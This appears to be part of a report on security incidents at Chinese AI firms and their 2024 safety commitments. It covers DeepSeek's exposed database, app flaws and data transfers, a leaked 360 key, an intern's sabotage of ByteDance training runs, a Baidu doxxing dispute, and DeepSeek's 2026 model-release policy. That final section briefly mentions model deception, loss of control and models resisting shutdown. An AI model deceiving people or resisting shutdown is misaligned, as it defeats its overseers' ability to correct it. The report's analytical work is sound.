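Wiz told DeepSeek about the database at once and says DeepSeek "promptly secured" it. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* adds that the company restricted public access and took the database off the internet. Neither source gives the number of hours DeepSeek took.

This happened just after DeepSeek had reported a "large-scale malicious attack" and paused new sign-ups, according to Nolan (2025) in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* reports that DeepSeek gave few details of the attack. There is no evidence that the attack was connected to the open database.

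ClickHouse refuses outside connections by default, as its chief executive pointed out on X, so somebody must have changed a setting. One commentator on X suggested that attackers might have done so during a denial-of-service attack, in which they flood a service with traffic, and InfoQ said this could not be ruled out. But flooding a server does not change its database settings, so the attackers would have needed some other way in. It seems more likely that an engineer opened the database to reach it from another machine and forgot to close it, especially as "dev" in a host name usually stands for development.

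DeepSeek could settle the question, but it had said nothing about the cause when InfoQ covered the incident. A proper account would cover when the port opened, how many outsiders connected, whether the company replaced the leaked keys, and whether it told the people whose conversations were in the logs. Later reports on DeepSeek's dealings with the South Korean privacy regulator do not mention such an account. The company may have reported the incident privately to the Chinese authorities, as the Data Security Law requires, but the 2024 Commitments did not require it to tell the public.

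### Testing the incident against Commitments III and IV

A Beijing company signed for DeepSeek. Arguing that another part of the group ran the database would be a weak defence, because Italy's data protection authority wrote to both a Hangzhou and a Beijing company as the providers of the chatbot when it questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, an academic study of how regulators responded (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

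DeepSeek broke the access control promise in Commitment III. The database required no password, and unauthorised researchers read entries in it. The promise is about who can reach the data, so it makes no difference that the researchers meant no harm. The API keys and backend details may also count as business secrets, which the promise covers too.

The readable conversations don't quite prove that DeepSeek broke its promise of encrypted storage. Encryption in storage scrambles the files on a disk so that a thief who takes the disk can't read them, but the database program unscrambles the records whenever it answers a query. ClickHouse could therefore have shown Wiz plain text even if DeepSeek had encrypted the whole disk. No outsider has seen the disk setting that would show whether DeepSeek literally kept its promise, but disk encryption would not have protected anyone here. A more careful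 company would have encrypted the messages and keys before they entered the log, or left them out of it, and DeepSeek did neither.

The exposed database was part of running DeepSeek's public service, because its logs contained conversations from that service. This weakens any argument that the host, called "dev", was not in deployment and so fell outside Commitment IV's promise on monitoring. Either nobody at DeepSeek noticed that outsiders could query the database, or somebody noticed and left it open. How badly this reflects on the company depends on how long the port was open. Three weeks would make it hard to believe that anyone was watching, whereas a reasonable monitoring system might have missed an exposure of one afternoon.

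**Penetration tests.** Wiz in effect ran a small, uninvited penetration test. DeepSeek would have found the same problem if it had scanned its own addresses while the port was open. But companies promise regular tests, not constant ones, and DeepSeek had signed only weeks before. It may not yet have run its first test under the Commitments, or an engineer may have opened the port after the most recent test. The incident is therefore a reason to doubt that DeepSeek tested its systems often, but it doesn't establish that the company broke its commitment.

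DeepSeek did best on response. Someone received the warning, understood it and had the authority to shut the database, in a week when the company was also dealing with a surge of new users and an attack. But Commitment IV also requires a plan with clearly assigned responsibilities, and the quick response doesn't show that DeepSeek had one, because a small company can act quickly without a plan. Closing the port also doesn't stop anyone from using keys they had already copied, and it is unknown whether DeepSeek replaced the keys.

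The best evidence that DeepSeek's security improved after the database exposure comes from South Korea, where the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) inspected its service in early 2025. Christakis and Raj report that the inspectors found security vulnerabilities, including in the access controls around development environments, and that DeepSeek fixed them during the inspection.

This sounds much like the open host dev.deepseek.com, but DeepSeek had already closed that database when the PIPC sent its first questions on 31 January. The inspectors probably found a separate weakness, or a broader one that had also led to the open database. In either case, DeepSeek still had to fix weaknesses in its development environments after January, so it had not fully learned from the first incident. It then made the repairs while a regulator was watching, but the Commitments provide no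 inspector who could ask for the same.

### What the open database says about staff

For some period in January 2025, a stranger with no account, stolen password or special skill could read what DeepSeek's users had typed. The incident mainly concerns access by outsiders, but it also supports a limited conclusion about internal access. Because the database required no password, DeepSeek could not have restricted it to the staff who needed it or traced a query to a particular employee by name. While it was open, anyone at the company who knew the address could also have read the chats.

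That conclusion applies to one database, and perhaps only to a few days. DeepSeek may normally have required staff to log in, and an engineer may have switched the requirement off by mistake. The incident doesn't show who could open the weights of an unreleased model, whether copying them needed a second person's approval, or whether the training cluster kept access logs. There is also no sign that an employee misused the data.

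I would be cautious about inferring that a company this careless with its logs is careless with everything else, because companies often guard their most valuable files better. A company can also close every port to the internet and still let hundreds of employees copy its best model, which no outside scan would reveal.

### DeepSeek's iPhone app

About a week after Wiz's post, NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, published an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its researchers ran the app on real devices, recorded what it sent, and found that the developers had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data without encryption. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, explained that anyone with access to a network carrying the app's traffic could read or change the unencrypted data.

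The unencrypted data consisted of registration and device details, such as the phone's operating system and language settings. NowSecure's summary also lists "prompt data" among the sensitive information at risk, but every chat address in its technical list begins with "https", which means the connection is encrypted. The findings therefore do not establish that conversations were sent unencrypted. Device details matter less than conversations, although NowSecure argued that a buyer who combined enough of them could identify individual users.

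NowSecure found other flaws in how the app stored data on the phone. The app used an outdated encryption method, Triple DES, with a key written into its code. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy of the app could use it to decrypt data from other copies. In the case NowSecure traced, the key protected only a user ID. The researchers also recovered a username and password from a cache, though an attacker would usually have needed the unlocked phone to do the same. NowSecure withheld the key from its report until the developer dealt with the key problem, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed it when the report was published.

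NowSecure's findings, like Wiz's, help promote a service the company sells. It acknowledged that DeepSeek was "high profile, but not unique", which is fair because many apps collect similar data. Sending device details without encryption could breach only the English version of Commitment III, because the Chinese version limits the promise to storage. Commitment IV is more relevant. If the app counts as part of the software DeepSeek deploys, a competent penetration test should have reported the missing Apple protection before the app reached millions of phones.

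### Prompts sent to Volcano Engine

The PIPC's inspection also found that DeepSeek had transferred users' personal information to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The PIPC announced this on 24 April 2025. DeepSeek had launched in South Korea on 15 January. Fortune (2025) reported that a month later it suspended new downloads at the regulator's suggestion, after admitting that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law.

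One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance company that had signed the 2024 Commitments. It received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. The regulator replied that DeepSeek did not need to send whole prompts for this, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), and DeepSeek stopped the transfers on 10 April.

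The PIPC estimated that the transfers might have affected around 1.5 million users. It also estimated that the app had about 50,000 daily users over a month, and 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million. If the regulator reached its estimate that way, it counted 30 times anyone who used the app every day, and the true number of people could be much smaller.

Commitment III does not say who gives the authorisation, so whether DeepSeek broke it here is open to interpretation. DeepSeek chose to send the prompts to Volcano Engine, so in the company's own view the recipient was authorised. The users did not know about the transfers and had not agreed to them. If the commitment requires their consent, DeepSeek broke it every time it passed on a prompt containing private information. The transfers did not involve a break-in, and better passwords would not have prevented them.

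DeepSeek also told the regulator that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity, unrelated to ByteDance's operations. If that is true, it supports the strict reading that Volcano Engine's signature does not bind the rest of ByteDance.

South Korea's intervention produced a better outcome than the Commitments alone could have. The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the transferred prompts, improve the security of the systems that process personal information, and appoint a local representative. DeepSeek had already added a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. Christakis and Raj say DeepSeek accepted the recommendations and reported its compliance on 28 April, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it partially accepted them. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The recommendations then had the force of an order, with a report due within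 sixty days and inspections planned at least twice a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

DeepSeek was much less cooperative in Italy, where it told the regulator that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator banned it. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. On their account, the company improved where a regulator could impose serious consequences, which is a poor sign for a pledge without them.

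### The private key in a 360 product

The other signatory with a documented exposure is the antivirus company 360. In March 2026 it released an AI assistant called Security Claw (安全龙虾, literally "security lobster"), a version of the open-source agent OpenClaw. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, promised it would "never leak passwords", according to Neowin's *China's biggest cybersecurity firm accidentally leaked an SSL key*. On 16 March the researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out a private key inside the installer, where anyone with a basic unpacking tool could find it.

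Websites prove their identity with a public certificate and a private key that only the owner should have. Whoever holds the key can set up a server that other computers accept as the real one. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the leaked key matched 360's certificate, which covered every address under myclaw.360.cn. It also found that 360 had obtained a replacement certificate with a new key on 16 March, four days after the old certificate took effect.

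DomainTools and 360 disagree about how much damage the leak could have done. DomainTools, which investigates internet domains, believed the addresses were the company's cloud servers, so it described how an attacker might intercept users' prompts, send them malicious updates or alter the assistant's answers. It reported no such attack. Coinlive relayed a statement from the 360 security team that staff had packaged an internal certificate into the installer by mistake. The team said the address pointed to 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, and offered no service to the outside world.

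The company's version fits the technical details better. A program that runs a small encrypted web service on the user's own machine needs a private key on that machine, which would explain why the key was in the installer. It would also mean that somebody had designed the product that way, so "packaged by mistake" may be a little generous. DomainTools inferred the cloud servers from reports about the software and from the ownership of the domain, and neither rules out a local address. An attacker could still have misused the key by redirecting a user's connection to another server, and 360 conceded a theoretical risk of interception. But TechSpot overstated the risk when it warned that criminals could use the key to impersonate 360 online, because the certificate covered only one part of the company's domain.

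Commitment IV fits the leak better than Commitment III, since a routine test of the installer should have found the key before release. Commitment III barely applies unless the key counts as a business secret, because it was neither training data nor a user's information. 360 quickly replaced the certificate, applied to revoke the old one and publicly explained the cause. DeepSeek had given no public explanation when journalists covered its open database. But 360 did not explain how the key got through its pre-release checks, which a security company presumably has.

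## Two insider cases at ByteDance and Baidu

The exposures at DeepSeek and 360 gave outsiders a way in, but two other incidents concern insiders at signatories. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models and then sued him, and a court ruled against him. In March 2025 internet users accused a Baidu vice president of helping his teenage daughter obtain strangers' personal details. Baidu responded with sweeping claims about how little its staff can see, and nobody has established that an insider there did anything wrong.

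### What ByteDance confirmed and what it disputed

The ByteDance case became public on 18 October 2024, when rumours in several WeChat groups claimed that an intern's malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. ByteDance responded the next day on Toutiao, its own news platform. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reported that the company confirmed it had already dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model-training project.

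ByteDance disputed most of the rest. It said that the figures for chips and losses were exaggerated and that the incident had not affected its official commercial projects, its online operations or its large language models. The intern had worked in the commercial technology team, which develops advertising technology, and had "no internship experience in the AI Lab", according to the company statement quoted in Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. Futurism reported that some readers on Toutiao did not believe the company.

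According to the company's internal disciplinary notice of 5 November, as relayed in ifeng's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), the intern, surnamed Tian, wrote and altered code between June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training tasks because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance reported him to his university and to two business alliances that deal with fraud and professional ethics, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

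These measures were all against one person. In the statements that the press reported, ByteDance did not say it had changed who could log in to its training machines or alter shared code. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) described a wider problem, that technology companies often give interns critical roles without matching security rules.

### Three accounts of the interference

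The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own version in October 2026, just after investors put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. He told interviewers that he had shut down another intern's programs to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted this was wrong but presented it as a kind of vigilante justice.

The afternoon one of these interviews came out as a podcast, former colleagues published a long technical report accusing him of much more. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇：一次无法自圆其说的“行侠仗义”* (2026), an article republished by the business site Huxiu, retells that report in detail. Z Finance cautions that the timeline is largely one side's account and that Tian had not yet responded publicly.

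| | ByteDance's notice (2024) | Tian (2026) | Former colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June to July 2024 | About ten days | Mid-March to 30 July 2024 |
| Conduct | Wrote and altered code to attack training tasks | Stopped another intern's tasks about five times | Corrupted data and altered software in at least two projects, and disguised the damage |
| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared resources | To free chips that one intern had monopolised | Resentment over resources |
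| What it affected | One research project | One intern's work | An academic project on fewer than 100 chips, then a video-generation project on several hundred |

Tian's story has changed. In 2024 he repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's unnamed source at the company, and Z Finance says he blamed other interns for the training failures. His accusers' account of how long the attacks lasted has also changed. In 2024, people who said they had worked with him wrote on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that the attacks had lasted two months. By 2026 the figure had grown to nearly five months. Z Finance partly explains the difference by reporting that the team found the earliest tampering only months later, when it went back through the history of the code. ByteDance may have limited its notice to the period it could prove best.

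The colleagues' strongest argument is against Tian's stated motive. He says he acted because one intern was hogging the chips, but the project that failed in March used fewer than a hundred, and according to Z Finance nobody was monopolizing chips at the time. Some of the alleged tampering would also have left chips stuck and idle, so nobody else could have used them. These objections matter only if Tian did the tampering. The colleagues' evidence that he did is a set of scripts that investigators reportedly found in his personal storage on 31 July 2024. Outsiders cannot tell from published code who wrote it, although the court may have seen better evidence.

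The colleagues partly support ByteDance on scale, since several hundred chips is a lot for one project but far below 8,000. But they describe the video model, Goku, as a core product effort involving dozens of researchers, while ByteDance called it a research project. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can treat a model as strategic before it has any customers.

### What he could reach, and why it took so long to notice

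Much of the alleged interference required no break-in. Tian's team kept data in shared storage, and according to the colleagues he corrupted files there that the academic project needed for training. The files held, in numerical form, the text from which the model was learning to draw pictures, and its pictures turned into coloured noise. The researcher in charge suspected a storage fault and spent weeks adjusting settings. Training recovered when the researcher downloaded fresh files from the internet and locked their permissions.

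The video project, by contrast, ran on machines assigned to other people. The colleagues say that records showed Tian logging in to one of these machines without authorisation. When his manager asked why, he said he had only done it to study the code. If the records are accurate, either the machine's permissions were looser than the team's rules or he found a way round them. Published accounts don't establish which, so "misuse of legitimate access" describes what happened on the shared storage better than what happened on this machine.

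One unresponsive machine can stall a large training job, because the machines work on separate portions of the data and have to combine their results at every step. A saboteur can exploit this, since engineers expect some hardware faults and those cause the same symptoms. The colleagues say the tampering happened rarely and at random, and that a suspect machine behaved normally when engineers tested it alone. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock from May to July. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a 2024 report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning team had struggled to find the source.

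Tian also attended the daily meetings about the failures and belonged to the chat group where engineers discussed what to check next. His accusers say he used what he learned there to stay ahead of the investigation. An outside hacker would rarely have that advantage. Investigators who suspect an insider normally keep the inquiry to a few people, but for most of this period nobody seems to have suspected one.

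Early on 30 July 2024, an operations engineer checking the software on a machine that kept failing ended the search when he found that someone had altered a standard component. The login records then pointed to Tian. These records had been available all along but were of little use until someone had a reason to read them. A routine comparison of the installed software with the official version could have revealed the change much sooner.

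Least privilege is the standard insider control that would have helped most, because it would have kept him off the other team's machine and prevented him from changing files he only needed to read. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared software would also have made the tampering harder. The separation between training and public service that Chinese standards now require would not have helped, because everyone involved was on the training side.

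### How the lawsuit ended

ByteDance sued Tian in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, asking for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, the company explained that Tian had refused to acknowledge how serious his actions were. The claim is the closest thing to an official estimate of the damage, and is a small fraction of the rumoured tens of millions of dollars.

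The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. The 500,000 yuan is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought. Z Finance describes this as the first-instance judgment and says the appeal court's decision was not yet public in mid-October 2026.

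ByteDance had presented its claim as infringement (侵权), a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract, so the award for breach of contract is a narrower result. The reports do not include the court's reasoning. The ruling does not necessarily confirm everything in the colleagues' report, since Tian could have broken his contract just by doing what he now admits. IT Home wrote that a ByteDance spokesperson did not comment on the dismissal when Bloomberg asked.

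*AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (Sing Tao Headline, 2026) describes a similar case, which prosecutors presented as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An engineer at an unnamed company logged in to a cluster after his department had moved off it and deleted 89 terabytes belonging to another department. The command ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost his appeal. The company had told staff that they would lose the right to use the cluster, but his old password still worked.

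Tian's career seems to have suffered little. Investors valued his start-up at $200 million, and its ten staff include other former ByteDance employees. This outcome makes ByteDance's reports to the industry alliances less likely to deter other interns.

### Which commitment would have covered the sabotage

ByteDance did not break the 2024 Commitments in this case, because it dismissed Tian four months before they were signed. It also signed only through its cloud company, Volcano Engine, while Tian worked in the commercial technology team. The case is still a useful test of what the Commitments would require if the same thing happened at a signatory now.

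No clause of the Commitments applies directly to Tian's conduct as he describes it. By his account, he stopped other people's tasks, which delayed their work but exposed no data and affected no public service. In December 2024 the drafters separately advised monitoring how people use computing resources, but the Commitments do not include that advice. Such monitoring would have addressed Tian's complaint that a colleague was monopolising chips, and it might also have recorded who was ending whose tasks.

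The commitments apply little better to the incident as ByteDance described it, in which altered code disrupted training. The monitoring promise in Commitment IV probably doesn't cover a training cluster. The promised response plan could reasonably cover a cluster that keeps crashing, but engineers working shifts for months would probably satisfy it, even though they were looking for the wrong cause.

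The conduct the colleagues describe would fall under the promise in Commitment III to address data poisoning promptly, which covers employees as well as outsiders. A signatory that took months to work out what had happened would struggle to claim it had acted promptly. Oddly, the promise would cover the damage to a small academic project but probably miss most of the damage to the strategic one, where the alleged tampering was mainly in software.

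The Seoul pledge on insiders, which ByteDance has not signed, comes closer to addressing the problem, but it covers protecting unreleased weights and is clearly aimed at theft. A company could argue that it does not apply to weights ruined during training. Unlike either pledge, Chinese law already requires companies to keep the kind of logs that identified Tian.

### Baidu's claims about staff access

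Baidu had been a signatory for about three months when its own case began. In March 2025, social media users accused the 13-year-old daughter of Xie Guangjun, a vice president in Baidu's cloud division, of doxxing, or publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them. The case caused outrage in China, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu Exec Tries to Diffuse Doxxing Controversy*. The Standard's *Red faced Baidu VP apologizes over daughters doxxing offenses* reported that her alleged target was a user of the social network Weibo who had criticised a post by fans of a South Korean singer, and that the user's family and friends were also harassed.

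Xie apologised for his daughter's behaviour. By then people were asking how a child had obtained the information, and some reports said her father had helped her. A screenshot was already circulating online in which the girl supposedly admitted that he had given her access to a database.

Baidu denied this in a statement on 19 March 2025. It said that the details came from illegal "doxing databases" on foreign platforms, which collect stolen private data, and that it had reported the false claims about Xie to the police. According to ThePrint, Baidu said that employees and executives at every level were "prohibited" from accessing user data. In the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China internet search firm Baidu's cybersecurity practice questioned*, Baidu's wording is that no executive or employee is "authorised" to do so. Baidu's security chief, Chen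 Yang, also spoke about data anonymisation and access controls, and the company set up a fund to combat cybercrime. In *Baidu stresses strong data privacy measures after executive’s daughter doxes netizen*, Chen described the statement as an attempt to restore public trust.

The promise differs between the two English versions. Even if access is prohibited, hundreds of engineers could still have working passwords. "Not authorised" could mean that the software blocks access, or only that the rules forbid it. Neither version means that nobody at Baidu is able to read user data.

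A complete ban, taken literally, is also hard to believe. Staff have to repair damaged databases, investigate abuse and help customers who have lost accounts, and some of that work involves seeing users' records. Baidu may have meant that nobody has standing access and staff need approval for each case, or that staff normally see only anonymised data. Either would be a good system, but outsiders would need to know the exceptions to judge it. The public wanted to know who can grant an exception, and whether a vice president could grant one to himself.

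### What evidence Baidu had for its version

Baidu's explanation of where the details came from is plausible on its face. The girl's alleged target was a Weibo user, and Weibo is a separate company, so Baidu's records would not obviously link the account to a name or telephone number. Databases that combine stolen records from many companies are made for this kind of search, and a teenager could use one without help from a parent in the industry.

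The evidence on staff access is much weaker. Baidu investigated itself, and no auditor or regulator is publicly known to have confirmed its conclusions. The company could show reporters the same details in a foreign database, or have a notary certify the search, and either would support its account of the source. Neither would prove that nobody had looked up the telephone number at Baidu, because the same number can be in several databases. Access logs for Xie's account during the relevant days, examined by someone from outside the company, would be far better evidence.

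The police report doesn't settle what executives can access, because Baidu asked the police to look into false information about the company. Even if they found that someone had invented the girl's confession, the question of access would remain open. The doubters had no real evidence either. They relied on the father's job and the supposed confession, which Baidu called false.

If Xie had given his daughter access to user records, Baidu would arguably have broken the access promise in Commitment III. The promise appears in a pledge about AI systems, though, so the records of a search engine or cloud-storage service may not count as operational data. If the details came from a stolen database abroad, as Baidu says, none of the six commitments applies to the incident.

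Baidu's public claim that it authorises no one is stricter than its pledge, since Commitment III lets a company authorise whomever it likes. Few signatories have said anything so specific about their staff, and Baidu did so only when a scandal forced it to address the subject.

### Admissions and assurances

ByteDance's case is better evidence about internal access than Baidu's because ByteDance had to make an embarrassing admission, that an intern could disrupt a training project for weeks at least. Its opponent eventually confirmed part of the story. Baidu was defending itself, and its claim that staff cannot properly reach user data would have helped the company just as much if it were untrue.

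The two cases don't show which company has tighter controls, because ByteDance publishes its disciplinary cases and so more of its failures become known. In its notice for the second quarter of 2026, ByteDance said that it had dismissed 114 employees in mainland China, passed eight of them to the judicial authorities on suspicion of crimes and sued six, according to IT Home's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026). Some had used their system permissions to look up confidential information and pass it to competitors. One, who was about to leave, had copied an internal code base and more than a hundred documents he had produced with AI tools, which contained confidential information.

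The notice shows that two years after Tian's dismissal, insiders at ByteDance were still misusing their access and the company was catching some of them. It does not mention model weights. The lookups may fall under Commitment III, at least where they involved Volcano Engine's systems, but the copying of source code probably does not.

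## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on withholding models

As far as outsiders know, none of the incidents at DeepSeek, 360, ByteDance and Baidu exposed the weights of an unreleased model. DeepSeek had less to lose from such a leak than many developers, because anyone could download its best-known models. On 3 December 2026 it set out conditions for withholding some future models, whose weights would then remain worth stealing for much longer.

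DeepSeek published on its website a 12-page summary (摘要) of an internal policy on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. The company's stated reason was a growing body of research suggesting that such models may already have the potential to cause such harm, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The most detailed press account of the document is 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), written for the technology site Zhidx.

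In 2025, a person familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had tested for such risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. The company did not announce the details, but it has now published rules about what should follow from the tests.

### Three levels in four risk areas

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the financial news outlet Yicai.

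In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing models whose weights are public and with a frontier group, the strongest models that companies offer only through channels they control. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model one of three levels in that area.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
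| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict countermeasures and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally; committee approval |

A model's overall ranking does not decide its level. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) pointed out that a model can trail the leaders in broad tests and still be worryingly good at one task. A model at L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks would presumably have to meet the L3 conditions before DeepSeek published it, because anyone who downloaded it would get all of its capabilities.

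The levels depend on what other companies have released, so if a competitor publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that would be L2 today could then count as L1. There is a reasonable argument for this, because an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from another. But if several developers reason this way, they can match each other step by step without anyone having to show that the ability itself is safe to release. DeepSeek may have seen the problem, since according to 程 it will record both the risk each release adds on its own and its contribution to total risk over time. However, the press accounts mention no red-line analysis at L1, where this gradual increase in risk would happen.

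The frontier comparison may underestimate the strongest models' abilities, since the companies that run them can make them refuse dangerous requests. This error would make DeepSeek more cautious, because its own model would appear to reach the frontier sooner.

### How DeepSeek decides on a release

DeepSeek's tests address three questions: what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 illustrated the second with deception, where a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to presents a different risk from one that can and does. The distinction between ability and tendency is more useful for a chatbot on DeepSeek's own servers than for published weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and change its tendencies.

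Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that its online service uses, because those filters stay on DeepSeek's servers when somebody downloads the weights. The filters are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Testing only the public chatbot would make the model look safer than the downloaded copy is.

Removing the filters still leaves the refusals that the model learned in training, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether DeepSeek also tests a copy with those trained away. Without such a test, DeepSeek could underestimate what an attacker would get. At L2 it promises to favour countermeasures that still work after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is probably the best such countermeasure, since it is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to undo a refusal. DeepSeek says it screens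 its data sources and filters the text.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and records how uncertain it is and why. In the red-line analysis, it compares the risk remaining after countermeasures with the most it will accept. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek said its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. The reports give no figure for any red line or for the size of the margin, and 程 names measuring that margin as one of the open problems.

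If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. Its options then include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The reported rule covers only release, so DeepSeek could keep training such a model or using it internally, whereas the Seoul Commitments also restrict development.

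The AI science and technology ethics committee, which DeepSeek disclosed for the first time, supervises and carries out the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairs, from management and the 安全, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. This arrangement is much more specific than Commitment I, which asks only for "appropriate" measures when a company publishes a model. But the committee's regular members all work for DeepSeek, and some come from teams with an interest in releasing products. 刘 doubted whether companies would keep to their own rules when safety and commercial interests conflicted.

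DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short public description, with every general-purpose model it releases. The card is to include a summary of the test results, the areas of risk covered and the reasons for the decision to release. If DeepSeek does this, its future models will no longer be among the many Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure. Because a model card comes with a release, the public may never hear of a model that DeepSeek decided not to release in any form.

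DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results came out on 25 November. This is better evidence than the company's own statement that it tests its models, although DeepSeek chose the evaluator. The evaluation covered the model's systemic risk and was not an audit of DeepSeek's servers or staff permissions.

### What DeepSeek promised and what reporters inferred

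DeepSeek promised to keep publishing weights, subject to these conditions. Exame noted that the company did not announce that it was closing any particular model. DeepSeek also said that open weights help research, make models easier to inspect and let users keep their data on their own machines. This continues its earlier position. In a document on its training methods, it had described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach". Headlines about DeepSeek rewriting the rules are therefore premature. The conditions could block downloads of many models or of none, depending on how strictly the committee applies them.

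Some of the coverage was also imprecise about the policy's terms. 程's article opens by saying that DeepSeek had drawn "three red lines" for its models, but L1 to L3 are levels of ability, while the red lines are limits on risk. Actualno reports DeepSeek as saying that the release of an L3 model "may be" stopped if there is no documented margin. The Chinese reports use 不得, "must not", and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) likewise says DeepSeek cannot publish the weights in that case, so the stricter version is almost certainly right.

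Actualno called the policy a direct consequence of a change of attitude in China. It cited as evidence the growing abilities of AI agents and the third version of TC260's framework, published in September 2026, which warned that the most powerful models might resist being shut down. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the reports quote nothing from DeepSeek that confirms it.

European rules may have mattered at least as much. The European Union uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice singles out nearly the same four areas. That European rules influenced the policy is also an inference, and a slightly surprising one, because DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. If the inference is right, DeepSeek's drafters probably knew that the code also asks developers to protect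 unreleased weights from insiders.

### One sentence about security

程's account contains one sentence on protecting the models. DeepSeek will apply cybersecurity protection to its models and the infrastructure behind them, because unauthorised release, unauthorised access or the theft of model parameters (未授权发布、未授权访问或模型参数被窃取) could create systemic risks.

DeepSeek has gone further than it did in the 2024 Commitments by naming the parameters, or weights. The sentence is also less ambiguous than usual because it uses 网络安全, the ordinary Chinese term for cybersecurity, rather than 安全 alone, which could have meant content filtering.

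"Unauthorised release" is the phrase most relevant to employees. It covers a thief posting the weights online, but also an engineer uploading a withheld model without permission or publishing the wrong version by mistake. "Unauthorised access" covers staff who open files without permission. Neither phrase clearly covers an engineer who is allowed to read the weights but keeps a private copy, though taking that copy to a competitor would be theft.

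In this sentence, DeepSeek lists what could go wrong but doesn't say how it will prevent it. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, is more concrete about unreleased weights. Its measures include encrypting them, limiting unmonitored internal access and guarding against insiders. An auditor could check each of these, but "cybersecurity protection" is so vague that almost any firewall would count.

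No press account of DeepSeek's policy mentions access logs, the storage of withheld weights, a second person's approval for copying them, rules for employees and contractors, a duty to report break-ins, or an outside security audit. These omissions are weak evidence that the policy itself lacks such measures. Reporters mainly wanted to know whether DeepSeek would stay open, and one condensing 12 pages could easily have dropped a line about logs. DeepSeek also published only a summary, so its full internal rules may go further.

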